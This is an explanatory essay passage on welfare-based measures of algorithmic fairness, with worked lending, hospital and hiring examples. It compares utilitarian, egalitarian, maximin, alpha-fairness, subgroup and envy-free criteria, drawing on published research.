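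An invented group of 100 applicants shows why all three are possible. Suppose that repaying adds 50 points to a score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank is more cautious and lends without regulation only above 80%. In the group, 30 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. If the bank approves the safest applicants first, the group's average score changes as follows:

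| Applicants approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 30 (no constraint) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +11.5 |
| 80 | +4.0 |
| 100 | −1.0 |

A constraint that makes the bank approve 50 people helps the group, because the 20 extra loans are unprofitable for the bank but good for the borrowers. At 80 approvals the group still gains, but less than it would have with no constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100 the group loses, which they call active harm. An unconstrained bank can't cause active harm if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

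Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. They also found that fairness constraints do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, since some of the people it considers too risky are good borrowers. Instead of equalizing rates, they suggest maximizing the group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. The bank would then lend more than it otherwise would, but stop when further loans no longer helped. This requires a reliable model of how loans affect people, which a regulator that has assumed the wrong utilities lacks.

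Long-term effects can also reduce the losses that a fairer policy appears to cause. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's own losses. On past data, no other policy is better than any of these on one count without being worse on the other. But once each policy has changed the population it is applied to, a fairer one can be better on both counts. With credit-score data, when rejections cost the lender nothing, fairer policies did better on both counts than policies that gave fairness only a small weight.

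An outcome that benefits the lender may still harm applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender whose loss is based on wrong predictions can gain because applicants have become less likely to repay. If applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. If defaulting reduces their chance to 10%, the lender can reject them next time and be wrong only a tenth of the time.

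### A cancer drug that harms some patients

In the cancer drug example from Baumann and colleagues, the favourable decision, treatment, can leave a patient worse off. A cure without side effects has a utility of 0, serious side effects −0.8 and no treatment −0.4. If p is a patient's chance of having no side effects, the expected utility of treatment is −0.8 × (1 − p), which is better than −0.4 only if p is above 50%. If p is 40%, the expected utility is −0.48 with the drug and −0.40 without it.

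The hospital also has a cutoff of 50%, because treating side effects is expensive. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. Baumann and colleagues attribute the higher risk to clinical trials that didn't represent the minority properly. If the hospital treated more minority patients to achieve statistical parity, each additional patient would be below the 50% cutoff and could expect to be worse off. Parity can still seem justified, because a person's risk of side effects has no bearing on how much they deserve to be free of cancer.

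To see the effect on the whole group, suppose that there are 100 patients in each group and only two levels of risk. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 90% chance of no side effects | 60 | 20 |
| Patients with a 40% chance of no side effects | 40 | 80 |
| Treated without a constraint | 60 | 20 |
| Average utility | −0.208 | −0.336 |
| Treated under statistical parity | 60 | 60 |
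| Average utility | −0.208 | −0.368 |

Suppose also that the value of a treatment to the hospital is p − 0.5. The hospital then loses 0.1 for each additional patient it treats who has a 40% chance, and would lose 0.4 for each patient with a 90% chance it stopped treating. So it meets the constraint by treating 40 more minority patients. Treatment rates are now equal, but the minority is worse off than before, and the gap between the groups has grown from 0.128 to 0.160. In other cases the hospital might also treat fewer majority patients, and Baumann and colleagues expect that this would leave both groups worse off.

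The guarantee that Theorem 4 seems to give the minority fails in this example because the extra treatments have a lower expected value than no treatment. The minority can therefore lose even though the regulator was right about which group was worse off.

The harm also depends on where the hospital sets its cutoff. Baumann and colleagues put it where the drug stops being worthwhile for patients. If the drug were so expensive that the hospital treated only patients with a chance above 70%, equalizing treatment rates would first extend the drug to minority patients just below that level. Someone with a 60% chance would be better off with the drug, scoring −0.32 instead of −0.40.

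## Whether the comparison is utilitarian or egalitarian

The welfare interpretation takes its vocabulary from utilitarianism, but its judgement that a gap between groups is unfair has a different origin.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating a welfare gap as unfair has four premises:

1. What matters about a decision is its effect on people's welfare.
2. We can measure welfare and compare it between people.
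3. A group's welfare is the average welfare of its members.
4. It is unfair for one group's welfare to be lower than another's, at least among people with equal claims.

Utilitarians can accept the first three. They reject the fourth, because they care how much welfare there is and not who has it. Suppose our lender moved its best loan officers from group A's files to group B's. It would find three more good borrowers in group B and miss 14 more in group A, while defaults stayed the same. With our usual utilities of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for a rejection, the averages would be:

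| | Group A | Group B | Total for all 200 applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 610 | 2.7 |
| Officers reassigned | 3.0 | 2.0 | 500 | 1.0 |

A utilitarian prefers the current policy because its total utility is higher. Someone who judges fairness by the fourth premise prefers to reassign the officers. The argument is therefore egalitarian, although it measures equality in units of utility. Baumann and colleagues likewise classify all the standard group fairness measures as egalitarian. Leben adds in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) that statistical parity in itself does not matter to a utilitarian, because equal rates give no information about the total.

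Utilitarians also interpret the first premise more broadly. They count everyone a decision affects, whereas group welfare includes only decision subjects. Leben imagines a risk tool used on 600 white and 200 Black prisoners. Release is worth 100 to a prisoner, and detention is worth −100 to a dangerous prisoner and −200 to a peaceful one. The public gains 400 when a dangerous prisoner is detained and loses 400 when one is released. The prisoners' average welfare is exactly −5 in both groups, so there is no welfare gap. If we include the public, the average is 162 per white prisoner and 75 per Black prisoner, mostly because the tool misses 50 of the 140 dangerous Black prisoners but only 20 of the 290 dangerous white ones. A utilitarian would want to fix that, but comparing only the prisoners' welfare wouldn't reveal it.

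### Why a utilitarian might still care about a gap

A gap can matter to a utilitarian if it lowers the total or is evidence that the total could be higher.

An extra dollar usually benefits people more when they have less money. In another of Leben's examples, a planner divides $10 between Alice and Bob. If every dollar is worth the same to both of them, a utilitarian is indifferent to how the money is divided. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, an equal split gives the highest total utility. For instance, if utility is the square root of the dollars received, total utility is about 4.5 when each gets $5, but 4 when one gets $9 and the other gets $1.

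The diminishing value of money gives a utilitarian a reason to equalize money, not utility. Utilities already reflect that diminishing value, so a utilitarian has no further reason to close a gap in utility. If people in group A would benefit more from a loan, a utilitarian would give them the next one even if they were already better off.

A gap can also indicate that the lender is overlooking good borrowers. To check, we look at the next loan instead of the average one. Of the applicants our lender rejected, 27.3% in group A would have repaid, compared with 9.7% in group B. Lending to a randomly chosen rejected applicant would have an expected utility of −0.9 in group A and −3.5 in group B. So although group B is worse off, the lender is missing fewer opportunities there.

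Finally, a gap between groups may cause later harm. Leben suggests that keeping peaceful Black prisoners in jail does extra social harm because it perpetuates a history of deprivation. He therefore multiplies the harm of detaining them, and the benefit of releasing them, by 1.4. Without this weight, utility is highest if the tool detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 33%. The weight raises that threshold to 41% for Black prisoners.

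Leben expects such weights to bring the groups closer to parity, but whether they do depends on the measure. The tool detains 17% of peaceful Black prisoners and 10% of peaceful white ones, and a higher threshold would narrow that gap. But it detains only 64% of dangerous Black prisoners, compared with 93% of dangerous white ones, and a higher threshold would widen that gap.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

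Harsanyi and Rawls both asked which rules you would choose for a society from behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi assumed that you would consider yourself equally likely to be anyone and would maximize your expected utility. Your expected utility would then equal the average utility of everyone in the society, so you would choose as a utilitarian does. Rawls thought you would be more cautious and choose the rules under which the worst-off people do best. This principle is called maximin because it maximizes the minimum.

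Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask how a randomly chosen, risk-averse decision subject would rate a model. Someone who receives a benefit b has a utility of b raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of benefit is worth less than the one before. The model's score is the average of these utilities. Their example has four models that set salaries for five people (the scores here use a power of 0.5):

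| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.996 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same average benefit, as do models 3 and 4, and in each pair the more equal model scores higher. Model 4 also scores higher than model 1, despite being less equal, because four people gain a lot and the fifth loses only 0.02. Anyone who cared only about equality would choose model 1. Rawls's cautious chooser would too, because the worst-off person gets 0.8 in model 1 and 0.78 in model 4. Negative powers in the formula represent greater caution, and the formula approaches maximin as the power goes to minus infinity. But the power has to be about −64 before model 1 scores higher than model 4.

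Whether this score is utilitarian depends on what b stands for. If b is a salary, the score is the average utility people get from their salaries, and it favours equal pay only because extra money adds less utility the more a person has. If b is a person's utility, the score gives extra weight to the worse off, which a utilitarian wouldn't do. Heidari and colleagues appeal to Rawls to justify the veil of ignorance, but their calculation is closer to Harsanyi's.

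They also trained models that had to reach a minimum score. On the COMPAS data, raising the minimum reduced the differences in error rates between racial groups, and the differences reached zero once everyone got the favourable prediction. This outcome is possible only because the score leaves out the harm to everyone else. When they predicted crime rates in American communities, the difference between the groups' average predictions fell and then rose as the minimum increased. The model met the higher minimum mainly by adding the same amount to every prediction, which does not reduce the difference between groups.

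### Parity constraints behind the veil

In Liang and Lu (2024), *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, the person behind the veil first learns which group they belong to and then everything else about themselves. They choose the policy with the highest value of

sum over groups of p × φ(W)

where p is the chance of being in a group, W is the group's average utility, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, only the overall average counts, as it did for Harsanyi. If φ flattens out, the chooser dislikes uncertainty about which group they will be in, so a gap counts against a policy. With a square root, for example, two groups at 2 and 2 are better than two groups at 1 and 3. For an infinitely cautious chooser, only the worst-off group matters.

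Even someone who dislikes gaps between groups may reject the standard fairness measures. Liang and Lu imagine a hospital that knows only which of two equally large groups each patient is in. In the first group 80% of patients need a treatment, and in the second 20% do. The right decision is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one 0. If the hospital treats everyone in the first group and no one in the second, both groups average 0.8. Equalized odds rules this out, because with so little information the hospital can satisfy it only by treating both groups at the same rate. If it treats half of each group, both average 0.5. If it treats everyone, the first group averages 0.8 and the second 0.2.

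Liang and Lu prove a general version of this result, which covers statistical parity, equalized odds, and equality of either error rate alone. Suppose one designer maximizes accuracy under one of these constraints and another maximizes welfare behind the veil. If the decision is good for some people and bad for others, the two designers will choose different policies for at least one population. Loans meet this condition if defaulting is worse than being rejected. The designers can still agree in particular cases. For instance, if most people in *both* groups needed the treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both designers.

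Liang and Lu conclude that parity constraints need a justification other than the veil of ignorance. But the hospital's best policy leaves no gap in average utility, so an egalitarian who compared the groups by these utilities would not object to it. The policy fails the parity tests because those tests compare treatment rates, and the same treatment is good for some patients and bad for others. The disagreement in this example is over which utilities to use, not whether equality matters.

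### Alpha fairness

A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into a single score for a policy. One well-known family of these functions is *alpha fairness*, where a number α of 0 or more determines how much extra weight the worse off receive:

score = sum of u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α), or the sum of log u if α = 1

With α = 0, the score is the utilitarian total. As α goes to infinity, the ranking of policies approaches maximin. The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness, because it compares gains in percentage terms. Suppose one applicant has a utility of 10 and would gain 8 from a loan, while another has 5 and would gain 5. A lender with α = 0 chooses the first applicant, because 8 is more than 5. A lender with α = 1 chooses the second, because a gain of 100% is more than one of 80%. (Heidari and colleagues also call their power α, but it equals 1 minus this one.)

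Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask when the policy with the highest score satisfies the usual fairness measures. In their model, a protected group starts with lower utility than everyone else, and the decision-maker can select a fixed share of the population. In one scenario, selection is worth between 0.2 and 1 to people in the protected group and between 0.5 and 1.5 to others. If the decision-maker selects 60% of the population, the two groups' selection rates are equal at α = 0.833. With a higher α, the protected group has the higher rate.

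Researchers found that statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, usually corresponds to an α well below 1. Proportional fairness, the most widely used version of alpha fairness, sets α to 1, so it often requires selecting a larger share of the protected group than of everyone else.

The exception is when selection harms some people. In a scenario modelled on borrowers who lose their homes after defaulting on a mortgage, a third of the protected group would be worse off if selected. If the decision-maker selects 80% of the population, parity would mean selecting some of these people, which is not the best choice under any value of α.

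Chen and colleagues think less of the other measures. They argue that if the decision-maker selects exactly as many people as are qualified, equalized odds holds only if those selected are the qualified people, so it rewards accuracy and not fairness. But they assume that every qualified person in a group is selected before any unqualified one, and real lenders make mistakes. The lender in our example approves nearly as many people as would repay (94 compared with 90), and it satisfies equalized odds while rejecting a fifth of the good borrowers in each group.

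Alpha fairness also requires every utility to be positive, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to all of them where necessary. This doesn't affect a welfare gap, but it can change which policy has the highest alpha-fairness score. If we apply the formula to the group averages in our table, reassigning the loan officers scores higher than the current policy when α is above about 2.3. If we first add 5 to every applicant's utility, α has to be above about 6.7. A value of α therefore doesn't represent a definite degree of concern for the worse off until someone has justified the choice of zero point for utility.

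We can infer the weights from a lender's decisions instead of choosing them in advance. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that a model's decisions can be treated as maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. If a lender gives a loan to someone who would gain 5 from it rather than someone who would gain 10, it acts as if the first person's welfare were worth at least twice as much as the second's. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while maximin puts all the weight on the worst-off person.

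### Adding up accuracy and fairness

Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism that doesn't use the veil. Suppose that both individuals and society maximize expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies this theorem to measures instead of people. Imagine one agent who cares only about a model's accuracy, another who cares only about equal opportunity, and so on. Kinney argues that if all of these agents are indifferent between two lotteries over a model's results, someone who shares all their concerns should be indifferent too. The model's overall value is then, apart from a constant,

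weight 1 × utility of measure 1 + weight 2 × utility of measure 2 + …

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or the utilities. Kinney leaves those to moral and political debate, but argues that the rule for combining them, a weighted sum, should not be in dispute.

When the agents are real people, egalitarians can reject the indifference condition. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two groups gets a utility of 10 per person, and the other group gets 0. Under a second policy, the coin decides whether everyone gets 10 or everyone gets 0. Each person has a 50% chance of getting 10 under either policy, so the condition requires society to be indifferent between the two policies. But only the first policy produces a gap between the groups, which is 10 whichever way the coin lands.

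Kinney accepts that a similar objection, by the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, has force when real people's welfare is at stake. He replies that it has no force when the agents are imaginary and only represent measures. One of the measures in the sum could be the welfare gap, so his use of the theorem is compatible with egalitarianism.

Kinney illustrates the method with COMPAS, where the results depend heavily on the choice of utilities. Two standard measures of inaccuracy came to 0.459 and 0.740, and the false negative rates of Black and other defendants differed by 0.145. Kinney first used the reciprocal of each number as its utility, which gave 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy and 6.90 for fairness. Someone who cared only about equal opportunity would then have rated COMPAS higher than someone who cared only about accuracy. When Kinney used the logarithm of 6.90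 for fairness instead, its utility fell to 1.93, below the accuracy score of 2.18. These are differences in units, like those that make it hard to compare one person's utility with another's. The theorem also allows negative weights, so ensuring that greater fairness never counts against a model requires a further assumption.

### Maximizing the total and compensating people for errors

A utilitarian could also maximize total utility first and compensate those who lose out afterwards. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, recommends assigning positive utilities to good outcomes and negative utilities to bad ones, choosing the system with the highest utility, and then compensating the people it misclassified. He sees no harm in estimating disparities between groups, but advises against calling these estimates measures of fairness.

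In principle, compensation can make both groups better off than a policy that narrows the gap. Our lender's current policy produces 110 more units of utility than reassigning the loan officers would. If utility could be transferred freely, group A could give group B 135 units, and both groups would then average 3.05, more than either would under reassignment. In practice we can transfer only money, and one reader of Gelman's post called compensation appealing but highly unrealistic. Our lender also couldn't identify the good borrowers it had rejected.

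Compensating people for errors also wouldn't close the gap. The lender makes 20 errors in each group. Suppose it could identify them all, and gave every good borrower it had rejected the equivalent of 10 and every defaulter the equivalent of 5. Everyone would then be as well off as if it had predicted perfectly. Group A would average 6.0 and group B 3.0, so the gap would grow from 2.7 to 3.0.

### Equality, maximin, priority and sufficiency

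Between maximizing the total and eliminating the gap, there are other rules for a just distribution, which Baumann and colleagues call *patterns of justice*. They give formulas for four. With W for a group's average utility, a policy is fair under each pattern if:

| Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equality | W is the same in both groups |
| Maximin | no available policy gives the worse-off group a higher W |
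| Priority | no available policy has a higher k × W(worse-off group) + W(better-off group), where k is more than 1 |
| Sufficiency | W is at least t in both groups |

According to *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), maximin allows inequality if it benefits the worst-off group, priority if it raises the weighted total, and sufficiency if every group reaches the minimum. Maximin is the case of priority in which k is infinite.

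To see how they differ, suppose our lender has a third option. It could keep its current policy but turn away 27 more good borrowers in group A, which would reduce that group's average to 1.7.

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Officers reassigned | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| More good borrowers in group A rejected | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If these are the only options, equality requires the third policy. Maximin requires the second, because group B does best under it. Priority also favours the second policy over the first if k is more than about 4.7, since group B gains 0.3 and group A loses 1.4. Sufficiency accepts all three policies if t is 1.7 or less, only the second if t is between 1.7 and 2.0, and none if t is above 2.0.

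Two features of the priority formula are open to question. It gives extra weight to whichever group is worse off, even if that group is well off in absolute terms. Philosophers who favor giving priority to the worse off usually base the weight on how badly off people are in absolute terms, as alpha fairness does. The formula also counts both groups equally regardless of their size. Our college example has 1,000 applicants from the standard group and 250 from the protected group, so each protected applicant would count four times as much as a standard one even if k were 1.

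Under maximin, whether a gap is fair depends on which policies are available. Baumann and colleagues recommend maximin for the cancer drug, where it would keep the hospital from harming minority patients to equalize treatment rates. In our version of that example, the hospital was already treating everyone who could expect to benefit, so no other treatment policy would have made the minority better off. By maximin, the remaining gap is fair, even though unrepresentative clinical trials caused it. If new trials were also an option, maximin might require them.

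*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* applies these patterns first to individuals rather than groups, so equality means the same utility for all equally deserving people. When a society falls short of that, the next step is to look at who is affected for signs of structural injustice.

### The levelling-down objection

Turning away more good borrowers in group A lowers group A's utility by 2.7 per person and does nothing for group B, but it is the only one of the three policies that makes the groups equal. In what is called the levelling-down objection, critics of egalitarianism such as the philosopher Derek Parfit ask how making some people worse off and nobody better off could be an improvement in any way.

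Hu and Chen show that common fairness constraints can have this effect. They study a model that draws a straight boundary through the data and gives everyone on one side of it the favourable decision. A group's welfare is the share of its members on that side. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, up to some tolerance. The effects of tightening it come in steps:

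1. The boundary moves slightly, but nobody crosses it. The model fits the data less well, and nobody is better off.
2. At certain values of the tolerance, a person reaches the boundary and their decision changes.
3. If that person loses the favourable decision, their group is worse off and the other group gains nothing.

Several such losses can leave both groups worse off. In the census income data, the welfare of men and women rose and fell irregularly as Hu and Chen tightened the constraint, and some of the "fairer" models were worse for the groups than less fair ones. Always choosing the fairer model therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires us to choose one option over another if everyone prefers it.

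This is consistent with Lemma 5, by which equalizing assumed welfare never takes loans away from the group with less of it, because the bank in that model sets separate rules for each group and equalizes welfare directly. Hu and Chen's model uses one boundary for everyone, and its constraint is only a proxy for equal rates, so the rates can move apart even as the constraint tightens.

Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among others, so turning away good borrowers could be better in one respect and still wrong overall. Hu and Chen accept that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality, but they object to making people worse off just to satisfy a metric.

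To prevent levelling down, Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equal welfare on the condition that no group ends up worse off than it would have been without the requirement. (They write "better off", but only "worse off" would prevent levelling down.) Our lender cannot meet both requirements, because group A would have to stay at 4.4 or above, and group B would reach only 3.0 even if the lender approved all of its good borrowers and none of its bad ones. Better data would therefore help group B without making the groups equal. Baumann and colleagues make the more general point that improved data can still reflect inequalities in society.

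A third reply distinguishes measuring a gap from requiring lenders to close it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A lender that has to close the gap will look for the cheapest way, which may be to turn away good borrowers. The gap of 2.7 can be evidence of unfairness even if closing it in this way improves nothing. The fourth premise then gives group B a legitimate complaint, but some ways of closing the gap might not answer that complaint.

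## Unfairness without a gap in average utility

A gap in average welfare between groups can be evidence of unfairness, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence of fairness, because people can have good complaints about a decision that leaves the averages equal.

### Equal averages and unequal shares

Suppose a lender's decisions give half of group A a utility of 2 and the other half −1, while everyone in group B gets 0.5. Both groups average 0.5. But if not applying has a utility of 0, half of group A is worse off for having applied, while nobody in group B is.

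A zero gap can be defended on the grounds that utilities already account for risk, but only if each person actually faced that risk. If everyone in group A had an even chance of 2 or −1, each would have been indifferent between that gamble and a certain 0.5, so nobody in group A had a worse prospect than anyone in group B. But if the lender gave 2 to people from one district and −1 to people from another, nobody in group A faced the gamble, and half of them were certain to get −1.

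As in the salary example, a threshold also shows the difference. If utility is 1 for anyone at 0 or above and 0 for everyone else, group A averages 0.5 and group B averages 1. Now suppose the lender splits group B in the same way as group A, with half at 2 and half at −1. The two distributions are then identical, so no utility function applied to these numbers can produce a gap, even though there is more inequality than before.

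To detect this, we have to measure inequality among individuals. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow an index that economists use for incomes. In the version they use for their experiments, it is

inequality = variance of benefits ÷ (2 × average benefit²)

The index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. To calculate the between-group part, we replace each person's benefit with their group's average and compute the index again. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The between-group part is zero exactly when the groups' averages are equal, so there can still be inequality within groups when the welfare gap is zero.

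Benefits can't be negative, so we add 1 to every utility in the example. Total inequality is then 0.25 when only group A is split and 0.50 when both groups are, and all of it is within groups. (Adding 2 instead of 1 would make the totals smaller, but the between-group part would still be zero.)

Speicher and colleagues measure a person's benefit as d − y + 1. The benefit is 2 for a borrower who gets a loan and defaults, 1 for anyone who gets the right decision, and 0 for a good borrower whom the lender rejects. For our original lender, benefits average 0.96 in group A and 1.08 in group B. Total inequality is 0.096, of which the between-group part is 0.0017, or less than 2%. The between-group part was also small in the COMPAS data. With one standard model, it never exceeded about 0.01 as the cutoff varied, while total inequality reached almost 0.6.

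Reducing between-group inequality can increase total inequality. Of all the models that reach a given accuracy, let M be the one with the least total inequality and G the one with the least between-group inequality. If G has less between-group inequality than M, its within-group inequality must be higher by more than that difference, because M has the lowest total. The theorem compares G with M, not with the model a lender uses now, so it doesn't imply that every reduction in a gap increases total inequality.

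Narrowing a gap between groups sometimes increases inequality within a group or overall. Speicher and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data under increasingly tight limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. Inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and at some settings total inequality was higher than with no limit.

Gaps between groups may still matter despite these results. With this benefit function, a perfect predictor produces no inequality, so the within-group part of inequality mostly reflects ordinary prediction errors, which may have nothing to do with prejudice. Speicher and colleagues accept that there can be legal or social reasons to focus on groups. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, recommends studying how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare both across and within groups.

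### Gaps that appear only in subgroups

Some within-group inequality follows a second demographic line. In an example from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A system gives the favourable decision to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else:

| | Men | Women | Average |
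|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average utility is the same across races and across sexes, but Black women get nothing. If the outcome y is unrelated to race and sex, the system also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

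Comparing all four subgroups reveals the unfairness. If a favourable decision is worth 1, the inequality index is 0.5 for the whole population. The between-group part is 0 when people are grouped by race or sex alone, and 0.5 when they are grouped by both. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further never reduces the between-group part. Once every person is a group of one, all inequality is between groups.

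The comparison stops being useful long before that limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. Even then, finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case, though ordinary machine learning methods can often handle it. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which one algorithm looks for the worst-treated group and another adjusts the model in response. On data about American communities, this approximately equalized false positive rates across every group definable by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes.

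The problem also arises unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often met the fairness constraint for each attribute separately but badly violated it for combinations of attributes.

Small groups cause a statistical problem. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups from a modest list of attributes relevant in Europe, many of which would have very few members in any dataset. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection.

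The weighting also discourages auditors from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted difference is 0.007, which passes. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted difference is 0.14, which fails, although the model is no worse. (Himmelreich and colleagues print 0.014, which is a slip.)

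One proposal is to test whether the model reaches a minimum standard for each group, while allowing for chance. The result depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and an audit covers 20 members of a group. A model that is right about only 11 of them passes if we presume it is fair, while a model that is right about 16 fails if we presume it is unfair.

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong argues that we must either keep dividing groups until only individuals are left or stop somewhere, and any stopping point leaves out people who may need protection. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion subgroups. Stopping where there is too little data is especially bad for groups that are rare in the data because of past exclusion.

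This is a serious objection to a purely statistical rule for choosing groups, but less so if we choose groups for moral reasons, such as a history of discrimination, because we then have a reason to stop dividing them. Even then, we can compare only groups that the data identify. Kong's example is an airport body scanner that recognizes only "male" and "female" bodies and so tends to flag nonbinary travellers as a risk. Dividing the scanner's records more finely can't reveal this, because they have no category for nonbinary travellers.

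### People who want different things

So far, everyone has wanted the same decision. When people want different things, they can have equal utility and still envy each other. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with two people and two outcomes. Person 1 has a utility of 1 for outcome X and 0 for outcome Y, and person 2 has the reverse. A division is *equitable* if both people have the same utility, and *envy-free* if neither would prefer what the other has.

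| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Utilities | Equitable? | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | 0 and 1 | No | Yes |
| X | X | 1 and 0 | No | Yes |
| X | Y | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Y | X | 0 and 0 | Yes | No |

Hossain and colleagues discuss the first row, which has a gap but no envy because both people have the same thing. We added the last row, where there is no gap but each person would rather have what the other has.

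A defender of the welfare comparison can call the last row wasteful instead of unfair because a swap would benefit both people, but this reply doesn't work when only one person envies the other. Suppose Alice gets a utility of 5 from a day shift and 3 from a night shift, while Bob gets 3 from days and 1 from nights. If Alice works nights and Bob works days, both have 3. Alice would rather have Bob's shift, but a swap would leave her at 5 and him at 1. The original assignment is fair if fairness means equal welfare, but Alice has a complaint if fairness means that nobody envies anyone else.

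The two views use different subtractions:

- Welfare gap: Alice's utility for her shift − Bob's utility for his shift
- Envy: Alice's utility for Bob's shift − Alice's utility for her own

The second subtraction uses only Alice's utilities, so we don't have to compare how well off two people are. If we add 2 to both of Bob's utilities, a welfare gap appears, but Alice's envy stays the same. Ignoring Bob's utilities is an advantage if we doubt that comparisons between people mean anything. It is a disadvantage if we can make them, because Alice's envy doesn't depend on how badly Bob would fare on nights.

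Like equitability, envy-freeness between individuals is usually too strict for loans. It is more practical when tastes differ, as with advertisements. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) adds that, unlike another approach to individual fairness, it does not require measuring how similar two people are. Hossain and colleagues relax it for groups by requiring only that, on average, members of one group do not prefer the other group's outcomes. If everyone values a favourable decision at 1 and an unfavourable one at 0, envy between groups depends only on the difference in their approval rates, so requiring no envy in either direction is the same as requiring statistical parity. When preferences differ, the two requirements differ as well, and Baumann and colleagues say that group envy-freeness does not fit neatly into their framework.

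Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, compare a group with itself under another treatment. If a system has separate rules for women and men, *preferred treatment* requires each group to do at least as well under its own rule as it would under the other group's rule. *Preferred impact* requires each group to do at least as well as it would under a policy of equal rates. A gap is then acceptable if closing it would only make people worse off, which answers the levelling-down objection. The comparison also shows whether a group faces a stricter standard, as in this invented university:

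| | Admitted under own rule | Would be admitted under the other group's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 60% |
| Men | 40% | 20% |

The university admits equal numbers of men and women, but women have to meet a higher standard. We can detect this by comparing welfare if we choose the right claim differentiator. If the extra 20% of women are as well qualified as men whom the university admits, comparing only equally qualified applicants reveals a gap.

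Preferred treatment can also miss unfairness. Hossain and colleagues imagine a system with a separate rule for each group. Group A's rule rejects all its members. Group B's rule accepts everyone in group B, but would recognize members of group A from their other features and reject them. The system passes because group A gets nothing under either rule. A welfare comparison would detect the unfairness, as would Hossain and colleagues' own test of group envy.

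Group preferences can also hide disagreement among members. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that some may not want what benefits the group as a whole. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) raises the same problem and cites an argument that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

### Wrongs other than low welfare

An employer might choose candidates with a tool little better than a coin toss and still hire the same share of every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a system treats some people relative to others, from non-comparative ones. A rejected candidate who says "you owed me a decision based on my abilities" is making a non-comparative complaint.

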